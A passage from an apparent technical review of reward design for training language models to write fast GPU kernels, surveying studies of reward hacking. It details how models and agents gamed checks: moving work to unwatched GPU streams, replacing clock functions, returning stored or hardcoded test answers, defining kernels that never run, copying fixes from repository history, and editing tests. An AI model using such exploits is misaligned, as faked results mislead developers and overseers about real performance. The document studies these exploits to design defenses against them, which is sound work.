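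Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. Each time the model writes code, the final agent reminds it that hidden data will decide its score. The final agent also spreads its effort over several strategies, while the original agent always built on its highest-scoring program. That change could keep the agent from basing all its later programs on one early exploit. A new rule also penalizes suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on other benchmarks, it never changed which program the agent chose.

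### Exploits that training spread or removed

When Li and colleagues first trained CUDA-L1, the model exploited the same gap in KernelBench's timer across many tasks, in 82 of its 250 kernels (32.8%).

A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once, but the timer measured only the main stream. A program that moved its work to another stream appeared to finish almost immediately. Li and colleagues report an overall speedup of 18×, although the computation was no faster.

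These exploits probably had extreme scores. If the 18× is an average over all 250 kernels, and the other 168 averaged 3.12× like the kernels in the final results, the 82 exploits must have averaged nearly 50×. Li and colleagues don't give the individual scores, so a few enormous values could account for much of that average. They also report the count only once, so it isn't clear whether the exploit spread gradually or became common early.

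The model also found other tricks. Some programs made the task smaller, for example by reducing the number of inputs to process. Others returned a placeholder that did the computation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users spotted this last trick, which the project had missed even though it was already looking for exploits.

Li and colleagues concluded that prompt instructions were not enough to close the timing loophole. They changed the timer to wait for every stream and added the checks described earlier. Training on speed then produced more believable gains, raising the median speedup of the model's kernels from 1.09× before reinforcement learning to 1.42× afterwards.

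Liu and colleagues directly tested what happens when exploits earn rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels, once with a check for exploits and once without, and kept the other settings the same. In a typical exploit, the program included a Triton kernel to satisfy the rules but never ran it, and skipped the real computation whenever it was in the mode used for timing. The check records which kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none do.

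Liu and colleagues applied the check when evaluating both models, so exploits could not raise either result. In the run trained without the check, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference stopped improving after about 50 steps, while in the run trained with it, the share kept rising well beyond that point. One would expect this stall if the unchecked model had learned to earn its reward through exploits, although they don't report how many it produced.

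Both runs capped the rewarded speedup at 3×, so the damage did not depend on an unlimited reward. A fake kernel that measured 3× or more earned the same reward as the best genuine kernel and was much easier to write.

In a longer run with the check on, a 14-billion-parameter model's share of exploits on KernelBench's Level 2 tasks fell from about 20% to about 3% as training continued. Exploits became more common among the agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues, probably because their exploits kept scoring, while those in this run earned nothing. The 3% is probably an underestimate, because the check that removed exploits during training was also used to count them. Any exploit it couldn't detect would have kept its reward and gone uncounted.

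### The exploits auditors found in agents' programs

The most detailed count of exploits comes from SOL-ExecBench. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions, or 589 of roughly 4,060. The last column of the table shows how far each exploit could raise a score in principle.

| Exploit | Submissions | Possible false speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at a lower precision than the task allows | 259 | limited by the GPU |
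| Replacing the functions that read the clock | 134 | unlimited |
| Moving work to a stream the timer doesn't watch | 100 | very large |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | very large |
| Others, such as moving work to a background thread | 29 | varies |

Low-precision arithmetic makes up 44% of the exploits, and it cannot produce an absurdly high score. Even if arithmetic takes up all of a kernel's time, a GPU that processes lower-precision numbers twice as fast can at most double the kernel's speed. The time saved is real, but the program does a less accurate calculation than the task requires. Whether that is cheating depends on the rules. Lin and colleagues accept lower precision when the results stay within tight error limits.

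About half of the exploits falsify the timing or reuse an answer. These could have scored at any level, but Lin and colleagues don't report the rejected programs' apparent speeds.

Some of these programs may have begun as mistakes. One recorded a sequence of GPU work to replay later, but the recording missed the stream that ran the main computation. The first run gave the right answer and passed the correctness check, while the timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly. An ordinary bug could have this effect, and selection for speed would favor it as strongly as a deliberate trick.

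The agents worked in rounds, and each new group could build on the valid programs from earlier rounds. Rejected programs were not passed on, so an exploit could carry over only if the checks missed it. Lin and colleagues don't break down the rejections by round, so it is unclear whether agents tried more exploits in later rounds.

Exploits of this sort also occur outside GPU kernels. GSO is a benchmark that tests how well models can speed up real software libraries. A change succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. The benchmark's team had GPT-5 compare each change with the expert's, and used a majority vote over several answers to decide whether it was an exploit. On average, GPT-5 flagged about 30% of attempts. Many of these failed the tests, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed. For OpenAI's o3, that share was as high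 as 30%.

The exploits varied a lot. One change caused the benchmark to time a different copy of the library from the one the model was supposed to improve. Another sped up a library by deleting a feature the tests didn't cover.

Most of these exploits were not very fast. As the required speedup rose, the share of tasks with a successful exploit fell, to between 1% and 5% at the 95% level. Exploits could still make up a larger share of successes at higher speedups, because these percentages are shares of all tasks and honest successes also become rarer as the requirement rises. If a model reached the 95% level on 20% of tasks, an exploit rate of 1% to 5% would mean that 5% to 25% of its successes were exploits. Exploits made up enough of o3's successes that removing them moved it from second place to sixth.

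METR, which tests what AI models can do, reported earlier cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models changed the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of the answer used to check their work. One case came from a task that asked o3 to write a fast Triton kernel. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* later focused on the task its author considered the most hackable, shortening the running time of a training script. This suggests that rewarding speed may encourage exploits, but the tasks differ in many other ways, including how easily a model can reach the scoring code.

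### Scores with a ceiling, and the missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of an open-ended reward. Exploits might be just as common under a score that saturates, and the main experiment in *SpecBench* gives some reason to think so.

In that experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible score was the share of tests passed, so it could not exceed 100%. Each visible test covered one feature, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together.

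Nearly every agent came close to the maximum visible score, but the hidden score often stayed far lower. The typical gap between the two stayed above zero throughout the search, and in several settings the largest gaps grew as the search continued. Most of the failures were not deliberate exploits. For example, an agent might write separate code for each feature, so that every feature passed its own test but the combination failed.

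One agent did produce an exploit when its task was to write a C compiler. The search had already found a genuine compiler, with 7,900 lines of code, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up the correct outputs for the visible tests in a stored table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the genuine compiler.

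A ceiling of 100% could not prevent this, because the honest program was still far below it. Similarly, capping a speed reward at 3× means an 18× exploit earns no more than an honest 3× kernel, but it still earns more than an honest 1.5× kernel.

Comparing models across projects doesn't settle the question either. Liu and colleagues tested AutoTriton, which another team had trained with a pass/fail reward for correctness alone, and found exploits in about 10% of its kernels on KernelBench's Level 1 tasks. Their own 14-billion-parameter model, trained on a capped speed reward with the exploit check, had exploits in 1.7%. But the two projects also used different models, data and checks, so the reward may not explain the difference.

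A proper test would train the same model with the same kernel tasks, timer and correctness tests, and change only the speedup at which the reward stops rising. That limit might be 2× in one version and 10× in another, with no limit in a third. The timer would need at least one known flaw for the model to exploit. At regular intervals, reviewers would check a random sample of programs without knowing which reward had produced them.

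If the programs were independent, about 200 from each version would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% exploit rate from a 20% one. In practice, the researchers would also have to repeat each version several times, because one chance discovery early in training can determine whether an exploit spreads through the whole run.

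## When speed rewards stall and when pass/fail rewards are cheated

The shape of the reward alone doesn't predict well whether training will lead to exploits. Speed training can get stuck on tiny gains long before the hardware limit, rather than producing faster and faster programs until it finds exploits. Some of the exploits it does find don't look fast, and models cheat on pass/fail tests too.

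### How training settled for trivial kernels

In the training run by Liu and colleagues, the share of kernels reaching a 1.2× speedup stalled early because the model learned to write a kernel for a minor step and leave the slow steps to PyTorch. In one program, its kernel did a simple summation and took 0.014% of the GPU time. In a better program, which fused most of the steps, the model's kernels took 86.15%.

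Liu and colleagues call the first kind of program lazy optimization. Its speedup is limited by how much of the runtime it rewrites. If the rewritten part takes a share f of the reference's time and nothing else changes, the speedup is at most 1/(1 − f), even if the new kernel takes no time. Rewriting 1% of the runtime gives at most 1.01×, and reaching 1.2× requires rewriting at least a sixth of it.

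These programs are correct and any small speedup may be real, so they aren't exploits. They are low-risk choices under the original reward, which was 1 for correctness plus the speedup. A trivial kernel at 1× reliably earns 2. An ambitious kernel that would reach 1.2× earns 2.2 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so it has to work 91% of the time to earn more on average. Even a 2× kernel has to work more than two thirds of the time.

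Baronio and colleagues had tried the same formula in a small experiment with Kevin. The reward leveled off and then fell, because the model focused on writing correct kernels and explored less for speed. Removing the correctness bonus also led to a plateau, so they settled on a bonus of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues first suspected that training was unstable, because the software that generates the programs and the software that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Discarding samples where this difference was too large made training steadier, but the 1.2× share did not rise above its earlier ceiling, so they then changed what they rewarded.

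### Rewarding kernels that do most of the work

The new reward adds the share of GPU time that the program spends in the model's own kernels, so a correct program earns 1 + speedup + share. Liu and colleagues also filter the samples before each update. They drop samples with a share of 30% or less, keep those with at least 40%, and keep those in between with some probability. The table shows the effect of both changes for a reference that takes 10 ms.

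| Program | Total time | Speedup | Share in own kernels | Old reward | New reward | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a trivial step | 10 ms | 1× | 1% | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0% |
| Fuses the cheaper half of the work | 7.5 ms | 1.33× | 33% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 33% |
| Fuses most of the work | 5 ms | 2× | 80% | 3.00 | 3.80 | 100% |
| Rewrites everything, badly | 12.5 ms | 0.8× | 100% | 1.80 | 2.80 | 100% |

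As the last row shows, a complete rewrite that slows the program down can earn more than a partial one that speeds it up. Liu and colleagues expect the speedup to dominate the reward because the share can't exceed 1, but one extra point from the share is worth as much as going from 1× to 2×.

At least the model can't gain by deliberately slowing its own kernel. If the kernel takes x ms and the remaining PyTorch operations take a ms, speedup plus share is (10 + x)/(a + x). This sum rises as x falls, as long as a is less than 10 and the speedup is below the 3× cap.

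The new reward and the filter substantially raised the 1.2× share in the comparison runs. On KernelBench's Level 2 tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's share rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after the full method. The two changes account for only part of that rise, which also includes the effect of the rest of the training.

Easy gains still grew faster than larger ones. The share of kernels at least as fast as the reference rose from 8.8% to 46.0%, while the fraction of those that also reached a 1.2× speedup fell from 64% to 43%. That fraction was 30% for AutoTriton, which was trained on correctness alone. A later project, *daVinci-kernel* (2026), adopted the same three-part reward.

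### Exploits that only pretend to contain a kernel

Some exploits in speed training earn the correctness reward without showing a speedup. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, the model often copied the PyTorch reference, which gave a correct answer at about 1× speed. Their formula gives that a reward of 1.3. A reward based on the logarithm of the speedup would be zero for matching the reference's speed.

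The model also wrapped broken CUDA code in a try-except statement, so that PyTorch ran when that code failed, or wrote a program that inherited the reference's method. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving a reward of 0 to any program that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions, the words "try" or "except", or the word "pass", which the inheriting programs used as a placeholder.

These exploits were frequent with a 7-billion-parameter model, which failed to learn the task. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, the exploits may be the only samples that receive any reward. They drew 16 programs per task. If 15 fail and one copies the reference, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the copy an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, the maximum for a group of 16. Switching to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model helped, but that model still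 left the computationally heavy operations in PyTorch and fused only simple ones.

Baronio and colleagues counted leaving operations to PyTorch as reward hacking and gave it no reward, whereas Liu and colleagues rewarded whatever speedup it achieved. Rewarding the speedup seems better if the goal is fast code, because PyTorch's convolutions come from cuDNN, a library that NVIDIA has optimized heavily, and the small models in Liu and colleagues' project could not write convolutions as fast. Even their well-fused program, the one at 86.15%, left a convolution to PyTorch.

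*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists six ways in which a program can appear to use a new kernel:

| Exploit | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's existing operation |
| Identity kernel | Gets the answer from PyTorch, then runs a kernel that copies it unchanged |
| No-op kernel | Runs kernels that add zero or multiply by one |
| Unused output | Runs a real kernel but ignores its result |
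| Ghost optimization | Puts the new kernel behind a condition that always selects PyTorch |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it |

PyTorch does the actual computation in all six, so the output is correct but the program is no faster. Some are slightly slower because of the extra kernel. They still earn reward because the tests cover only the output and the running time, although the task is to write a new kernel. In that project, a correct program as fast as PyTorch's compiled code earned about half the maximum reward.

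The project used two checks. The first traces names through the code from the program's starting point to see whether they lead to a kernel, which catches forgotten kernels. A ghost optimization can pass this check because the code still refers to its kernel, so GPT-5 also reviews each program for exploits. Liu and colleagues' check for kernels that never run would catch a ghost optimization but not an identity or no-op kernel. The share of GPU time those kernels use would usually show how little they contribute.

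With these checks in place, training raised GPT-5's share of correct kernels on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The average speed relative to compiled PyTorch rose only from 0.73× to 0.81×. The paper attributes this small gain to the reward's low emphasis on speed and to the model now solving harder tasks that offered smaller speedups.

### How agents cheat on pass/fail tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, tested how often coding agents cheat when only the tests matter. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, they gave the agent a folder with the problem, an empty solution file, most of the tests and the script that runs them. The agent had ten minutes and could read or edit everything in it. To detect cheating, they held back up to ten tests per problem, had language models review the solutions, and checked suspicious cases by hand.

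Nine of the problems had faulty tests. In one, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions should be correct, but for one input the tests accept only (20250126, 1). A program that doesn't cheat has almost no chance of producing that pair. The table compares those nine problems with the other 145.

| Behavior | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
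| Wrote test answers into the program, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Used a shortcut that works only for some inputs, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Wrote test answers into the program, 9 faulty problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The rates in the last row represent four, three and two problems, so the differences between agents mean little. The difference between sound and faulty problems is much larger. It fits the idea that agents cheat when honest work can't pass, but it may overstate how readily they do so, because writing in a valid answer that the tests happen to require is arguably reasonable. Gabor and colleagues point to another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose altered tests require wrong answers. On its contest problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Sonnet 4 about 5%.

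Outright cheating was also rare in *SpecBench*, the set of large programming tasks from Zhao and colleagues. The typical failure was a program whose parts worked separately but not together. In one database, combined queries failed because its parts didn't share information about the tables. The database scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones.

This gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps.

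Adding visible tests that combined features did not reliably help. It cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. A gap can also arise without exploits. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which its developers' test suite had never covered.

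Neither benchmark involved training the agents, but the same kind of cheating occurs during training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that builders of software-repair tasks usually copy a project's whole repository and reset it to a point before the fix. The fix may remain in the project's history. In early training runs for *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved fixes from this history or copied finished code from elsewhere on the machine. Hidden tests can't detect this, because the copied code is correct. To prevent it, the Maco-RL team deleted the history and the spare copies.

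Other tasks have tests that accept wrong code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model tried to write patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix. It succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from one benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, and on 9 of 112 from another, DeepSWE. Repairing the tests automatically is risky, since 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote rejected the correct fix.

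### Why exploits pay most on unsolved tasks

Suppose the policy uses an exploit with probability q and otherwise makes an honest attempt, which passes with probability s. If the exploit always passes, it earns 1 and an honest attempt earns s on average, so the slope for a choice between two programs becomes

q(1 − q)(1 − s).

The push toward the exploit is thus proportional to how often honest attempts fail. It is strongest when the model can't solve the task and disappears when every honest attempt passes.

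With a speed reward, 1 − s becomes the exploit's reward minus the average reward of an honest attempt. The table uses the formula from Kevin and assumes that honest kernels run at 2× when they work.

| Honest attempts that pass | Pass/fail exploit | Copied reference at 1× | Faked timing at 18× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.30 | 18.3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 17.2 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.77 | 16.2 |
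| 100% | 0 | −1.00 | 16.0 |

A pass/fail reward favors any exploit that passes more reliably than honest work. Once honest work always passes, the reward stops favoring exploits, but it doesn't remove any that the model has already learned. A speed reward favors copying the reference until about 57% of honest attempts pass, and discourages it after that. It favors faked timings however good the model becomes.

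The pass/fail formula also explains how a model can switch from correct solutions to exploits, as Khalifa and colleagues observed in some runs on arithmetic puzzles. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time, an exploit that always passes earns more on average.

But models that fail at the task don't always learn to cheat. Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Cheating appeared in just 1.2% of these examples. During reinforcement learning, two of the models then cheated 80% to 90% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, hardly ever did.

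The choice and order of tasks can also affect how long a model trains before exploits take over. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to find a safer order for the same programming problems, which let training run 96.6% longer before exploits became dominant. Leaving out the hard tasks is not a good solution, because when Baronio and colleagues trained a model only on easy kernels, its reward soon stopped rising. They then mixed easy and hard tasks in each batch.

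### How to tell a stall from a limit

When measured speed stops improving, the kernel may be close to the hardware limit, the model may be unable to write a better one, or training may have stalled at gains smaller than the model can already achieve. A designer can test the first explanation by calculating the hardware limit, and can separate the other two by giving the same model more attempts without further training.

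Liu and colleagues did this with their 14-billion-parameter model on Level 2 tasks. After three rounds of revision, 25.6% of its kernels reached 1.2×. More rounds raised this to 31.6%, and keeping the best version from any round raised it to 47.8%. Keeping the best version also favors lucky timings, but the increase is large enough to suggest that, on many tasks, the model could write a faster kernel than it usually did.

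A few extra attempts may not be enough to show whether a speedup has reached its limit. Baronio and colleagues describe how Kevin worked on a 3D convolution followed by three light operations. Its first version ran at 1.06×, the second didn't compile, and the third ran at 0.61×. The fourth reached 1.19×, which would have looked like the limit after two more rounds brought no measurable gain. In the seventh round, the model fixed the size of the convolution's filter in advance, which let the compiler unroll the inner loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93×.

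On Level 3, which contains whole networks, the model's limited ability seems to be the problem. Only 1.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels reached 1.2×, and keeping the best version from extra rounds raised this to 7.3%. Without the extra rounds, 12% of GPT-5's kernels did so, which shows that faster kernels were possible. Liu and colleagues suggest more training data and larger models for these tasks.

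The choice of reference can also hide a stall. Liu and colleagues found that 25.6% of the same model's Level 2 kernels reached a 1.2× speedup over PyTorch's eager mode, but only 1.9% did over compiled PyTorch. So most of the model's apparent progress beyond trivial gains was no better than what PyTorch's compiler does automatically.

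## Choosing a capped, tiered or open-ended speed reward

A designer who wants fast code has to decide how much to reward each further gain in speed and whether to cap the reward. Six projects that train models to write GPU kernels each made a different choice. Most chose their formula to keep training stable, and only one published a comparison with the plain speedup ratio.

### Six formulas and the reasons for them

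Kevin's reward is open-ended. A correct program earns 0.3 plus its speedup. Baronio and colleagues chose 0.3 after trying different weights for correctness and speed on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tried rewarding programs that merely compiled or ran, but the model then produced kernels that compiled and gave wrong answers. A cap would seldom have affected Kevin's legitimate kernels, because even the fastest of 128 attempts per task had an average speedup of only 1.10×.

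Liu and colleagues reward a correct program with 1 plus its speedup, capping the speedup at 3×. The cap keeps rare timing errors from producing huge rewards, and the researchers say current models seldom exceed 3× anyway.

CUDA-L1 (Li et al.) normalizes speedups by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, then clips the result at 1.5. The speedup at which the reward stops rising therefore depends on that average and standard deviation. If the speedups average 1.5× with a standard deviation of 0.4, the reward stops rising at 2.1×.

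Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use the base-2 logarithm of the speedup. To keep extreme results from dominating the reward, they clip the logarithm between −0.5 and 4, so it stops rising at a 16× speedup. The high limit makes sense for one of their two tasks, translating ordinary C programs into CUDA, because the reference runs on a CPU and the trained model's kernels averaged an 11× speedup. They use nearly the same recipe for PyTorch references, where most projects report much smaller speedups.

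The CudaPerf system also subtracts a penalty for unsteady running times and adds a score from a small neural network, which rates code features that tend to accompany fast kernels, such as the memory access pattern. The clip doesn't apply to that score, so the total reward has no fixed ceiling, and a model could learn to write code that only looks well structured.

*AMDKernelVault* gives 0.4 for compiling, another 1 for correct output, and up to 1.5 for speed. For a speedup s of at least 1, the speed part is

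min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5),

which reaches its maximum at 4×. Squaring the logarithm makes the reward almost flat near 1×, where timing noise is hardest to tell from a real gain.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, replaced the continuous scale with four tiers:

- −1 for a program that fails the correctness check
- 1 for a correct program
- 2 for a correct program that takes at least 5% less time than PyTorch's eager mode
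- 3 for one that also beats compiled PyTorch by that margin

Taking 5% less time is a speedup of about 1.05×, so this reward stops rising much earlier than the others.

The table compares five of these rewards for a program with the same speedup over both versions of PyTorch. It leaves out the separate bonuses for compiling and correctness.

| Speed reward | 1× | 1.06× | 1.2× | 3× | 18× | Stops rising at |
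|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup ratio | 1 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 3 | 18 | never |
| Ratio with a 3× cap | 1 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 3 | 3 | 3× |
| Clipped logarithm | 0 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 1.58 | 4 | 16× |
| *AMDKernelVault* formula | 0 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 4× |
| Tiers | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.05× |

The 18× column shows why designers add a limit, but the 1.06× column shows a less obvious risk, which is that tiers can reward small fake speedups. Suppose a coding habit makes any kernel look 6% faster than it is. For a kernel that runs at 1×, the habit adds 0.06 to the speedup ratio and 0.003 to the AMDKernelVault reward, but it adds 2 to the tiered reward. Tiers therefore greatly increase the incentive to fake a small speedup, even though they remove the incentive to fake a huge one. This matters because most of the shortcuts that Hari and colleagues found when they audited the agents' programs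 gave speedups too small to exceed the hardware limit.

### What a cap does to a rare exploit

In the earlier example, one in 1,000 of the model's programs is an exploit measured at 18×, and the rest are honest kernels at 1.5×. With an open-ended speedup ratio as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β = 2.39, full optimization multiplies the exploit's odds by 999, so half of all programs become exploits. A 3× cap reduces the exploit's reward advantage over the honest kernels from 16.5 to 1.5. Its odds then grow by a factor of exp(1.5/2.39), about 1.9, and its share rises from 0.1% to 0.19%.

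The cap also lets the designer use a weaker penalty, which leaves the model more room to learn genuine speedups. The last column of the table applies with or without the cap, because 1.5× and 2× are both below it.

| Penalty strength β | Exploits without a cap | Exploits with a 3× cap | Increase in the odds of 2× over 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.12% | 1.05 times |
| 2.39 | 50% | 0.19% | 1.23 times |
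| 1 | over 99.9% | 0.45% | 1.65 times |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.7 times |
| 0.217 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10 times |

The important quantity is the extra reward from an exploit divided by the extra reward from an honest improvement. Starting from a 1.5× speedup, reaching 18× with an exploit adds 33 times as much reward as reaching an honest 2× under the open-ended ratio. The figure is 8.2 for the clipped logarithm, 5.6 for the AMDKernelVault formula and 3 for the 3× cap. Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change these figures, so they allow a fair comparison between formulas with different scales.

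Without a penalty, the exploit still scores higher under the capped reward until the model can write legitimate kernels that also reach the cap. Liu and colleagues therefore needed their exploit check as well as the cap.

Selection without training has the same weakness. In the earlier best-of-n example, where honest 2.5× kernels are ten times as common as the 18× exploit, a 3× cap changes nothing because the exploit still scores highest. If the designer lowers the cap to 2.5× and breaks ties at random, best-of-n with 1,000 draws returns the exploit about 9% of the time instead of 63%, and the average real speedup rises from 1.55× to 2.36×.

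GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the benefit of a cap. Suppose a group contains seven honest kernels at 1.5× and the 18× exploit. If the trainer only subtracts the average, a 3× cap lowers the exploit's advantage from 14.4 to 1.3. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is 2.65 with or without the cap. Liu and colleagues and AMDKernelVault both leave out the division, so their caps still lower an exploit's advantage. CUDA-L1's clip has no effect on this group if GRPO normalizes the rewards again afterwards, because the exploit's advantage returns to 2.65.

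A cap does help when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, provided honest kernels reach the cap. In the earlier group with two kernels at 1×, three at 2×, two at 4× and an exploit at 90×, the open-ended ratio gave even the 4× kernels a negative advantage. With a 3× cap, the 4× kernels and the exploit all get an advantage of +1.12.

### The honest gains that a cap ignores

The drawback of a cap is that a rare, much faster legitimate kernel receives no more reward than an ordinary one at the cap. How often this happens depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, the share of its kernels for KernelBench's Level 2 tasks that ran at least twice as fast as eager PyTorch rose from only 0.4% to 1.5%. Their 3× cap can therefore have withheld very little reward from legitimate kernels on those tasks.

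The same cap would be a poor choice for a stronger model. CUDA Agent, which Dai and colleagues trained with tiered rewards, produced kernels with a geometric mean speedup of 3.27× over eager PyTorch on Level 2. A 3× cap would have given its typical kernel there the same reward as one twice as fast. Against compiled PyTorch, the speedup was still 2.80×, so the cap would leave little room to reward further improvement.

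The AMDKernelVault paper calls its 4× limit conservative because speedups during training usually stay well below it. Yet four of its five worked examples exceed the limit, with speedups of 4.22×, 5.18×, 6.79× and 9.13×. The kernels at 5.18× and 9.13× both earned the maximum total of 2.9, so the reward gave the model no reason to prefer the faster one. The examples illustrate how the model corrects its mistakes, and five are too few to show how often the limit applies.

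The sensitivity test in AMDKernelVault includes no results for caps other than 4×, so a designer can't use it to choose between 3×, 4× and 8×. The paper only rates the cap's importance as "Low" and remarks that the cap stabilizes late training against noisy speedups above 15×. It doesn't report how many of the speedups above 15× were noise and how many were exploits.

According to the same test, two other choices are much more important. The first, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, is described there as critical. The second, the 0.4 reward for compiling, raised the share of samples with a usable training signal from almost nothing to about 44%. Baronio and colleagues had found this kind of partial credit harmful, but they had moved to a stronger model. That may explain the difference, since partial credit helps most when almost every program fails.

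### Tiers compared with a raw speed reward

Dai and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a model with 230 billion parameters (23 billion active at a time) as an agent that can compile, test and profile its kernels over many turns. One version used the tiers, and the other earned the raw speedup over compiled PyTorch for a correct kernel and −1 for an incorrect one. The table shows results for both versions and the untrained model on all 250 KernelBench tasks.

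| Measure | Before training | Raw speed reward | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels | 74.0% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than eager PyTorch | 43.6% | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than compiled PyTorch | 27.2% | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric mean speedup over eager | 0.95× | 1.70× | 2.60× |
| Geometric mean speedup over compiled | 0.69× | 1.25× | 2.11× |

The two rewards produced nearly the same number of correct kernels, but the tiers produced far more fast ones. The share of kernels faster than compiled PyTorch is a somewhat biased measure, because it is close to what the tiers reward. But the tiers also did better on mean speedup, which doesn't have this bias.

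Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to outliers and to a bias toward easy kernels. The bias arises because tasks with larger speedup gains have more influence on training. On a task where PyTorch's compiler already does well, going from 0.95× to 1.15× may take real skill but adds only 0.2 to the raw reward. On an easy task, fusing two operations might take a kernel from 5× to 8× and add 3, giving that task 15 times as much influence. Under the tiers, the hard improvement earns a full point if the kernel already beat eager PyTorch, while the easy one earns nothing more.

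This explanation depends partly on the training algorithm. Dai and colleagues used PPO, which is older than GRPO and trains a second network to predict each program's reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would put the two tasks on the same scale, so tiers might help less with GRPO.

The tiers also make ambitious kernels more worth attempting. Suppose the model can either write a safe kernel that matches both versions of PyTorch or attempt a faster one that might fail. The table shows how often the attempt must succeed to earn more on average than the safe kernel. The AMDKernelVault figures assume a failed attempt still compiles.

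| Reward | Attempt at 1.2× | Attempt at 2× | Attempt at 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 plus speedup, 0 for failure | 87% | 57% | 39% |
| Raw speedup, −1 for failure | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| *AMDKernelVault* formula | 97% | 73% | 51% |
| Tiers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An attempt at a 1.2× speedup has to work 91% of the time to be worth the risk under the raw reward that Dai and colleagues tested, but only half the time under the tiered reward. The 91% threshold is the same as in the original reward of Liu and colleagues, whose model ended up writing trivial kernels. The lower threshold under the tiers could explain much of the difference in the share of kernels that beat the compiler. The argument is weaker for an agent than for a model with a single attempt, because the agent can go back to its safe kernel after a failure.

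A reward that stops rising at about 1.05× still led to an average speedup of 2.11×, partly because the evaluation kept the fastest correct kernel from each run of up to 200 turns. A change that reliably beats the compiler by 5%, such as fusing several operations, also often saves much more than 5%. And a kernel well above the 1.05× threshold is less likely to lose its top-tier reward to timing noise.

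These results don't measure reward hacking, and Dai and colleagues don't report how many exploits either version produced. They protected the test and timing scripts from editing, blocked PyTorch's ready-made functions, and removed training tasks whose output was constant or nearly the same for different inputs. Any exploit that got past these defenses would have counted as a success in both columns.

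The averages can't reveal exploits either. A geometric mean gives little weight to extreme values, so the raw reward's 1.25× could occur even if a tenth of the correct kernels had a false speedup of 18× and the rest averaged 0.93×. The comparison supports using tiers to get more fast kernels across many tasks, but it doesn't show whether they lead to fewer exploits.

Comparing results between projects doesn't help in choosing a reward formula. Mahmud and colleagues report a mean speedup of 6.41× on KernelBench for CudaPerf, against 3.09× for CUDA Agent and 1.10× for Kevin. Baronio and colleagues obtained the same figure for Kevin on their own set of 100 tasks, only 20 of which came from KernelBench. Mahmud and colleagues report that 86% of CUDA Agent's kernels were correct, while Dai and colleagues report 98.8%. The projects also differ in their models, training data and number of attempts.

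### Time limits as a pass/fail speed reward

A designer can also reward speed by adding a time limit to the correctness tests, without timing programs against each other. A program passes if it gives the right answers within the limit, and earns nothing extra for being faster. CUDA Agent's upper two tiers work much like two time limits, set by the two versions of PyTorch.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues studied this kind of reward on programming-contest problems in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026). A brute-force program can solve a small case quickly but run out of time or memory on a large one. The researchers trained separate copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, varying only the size of the largest test inputs. The loosest tests used inputs under 100 characters, and the strictest used all the available inputs. They evaluated every copy on new problems with the full tests.

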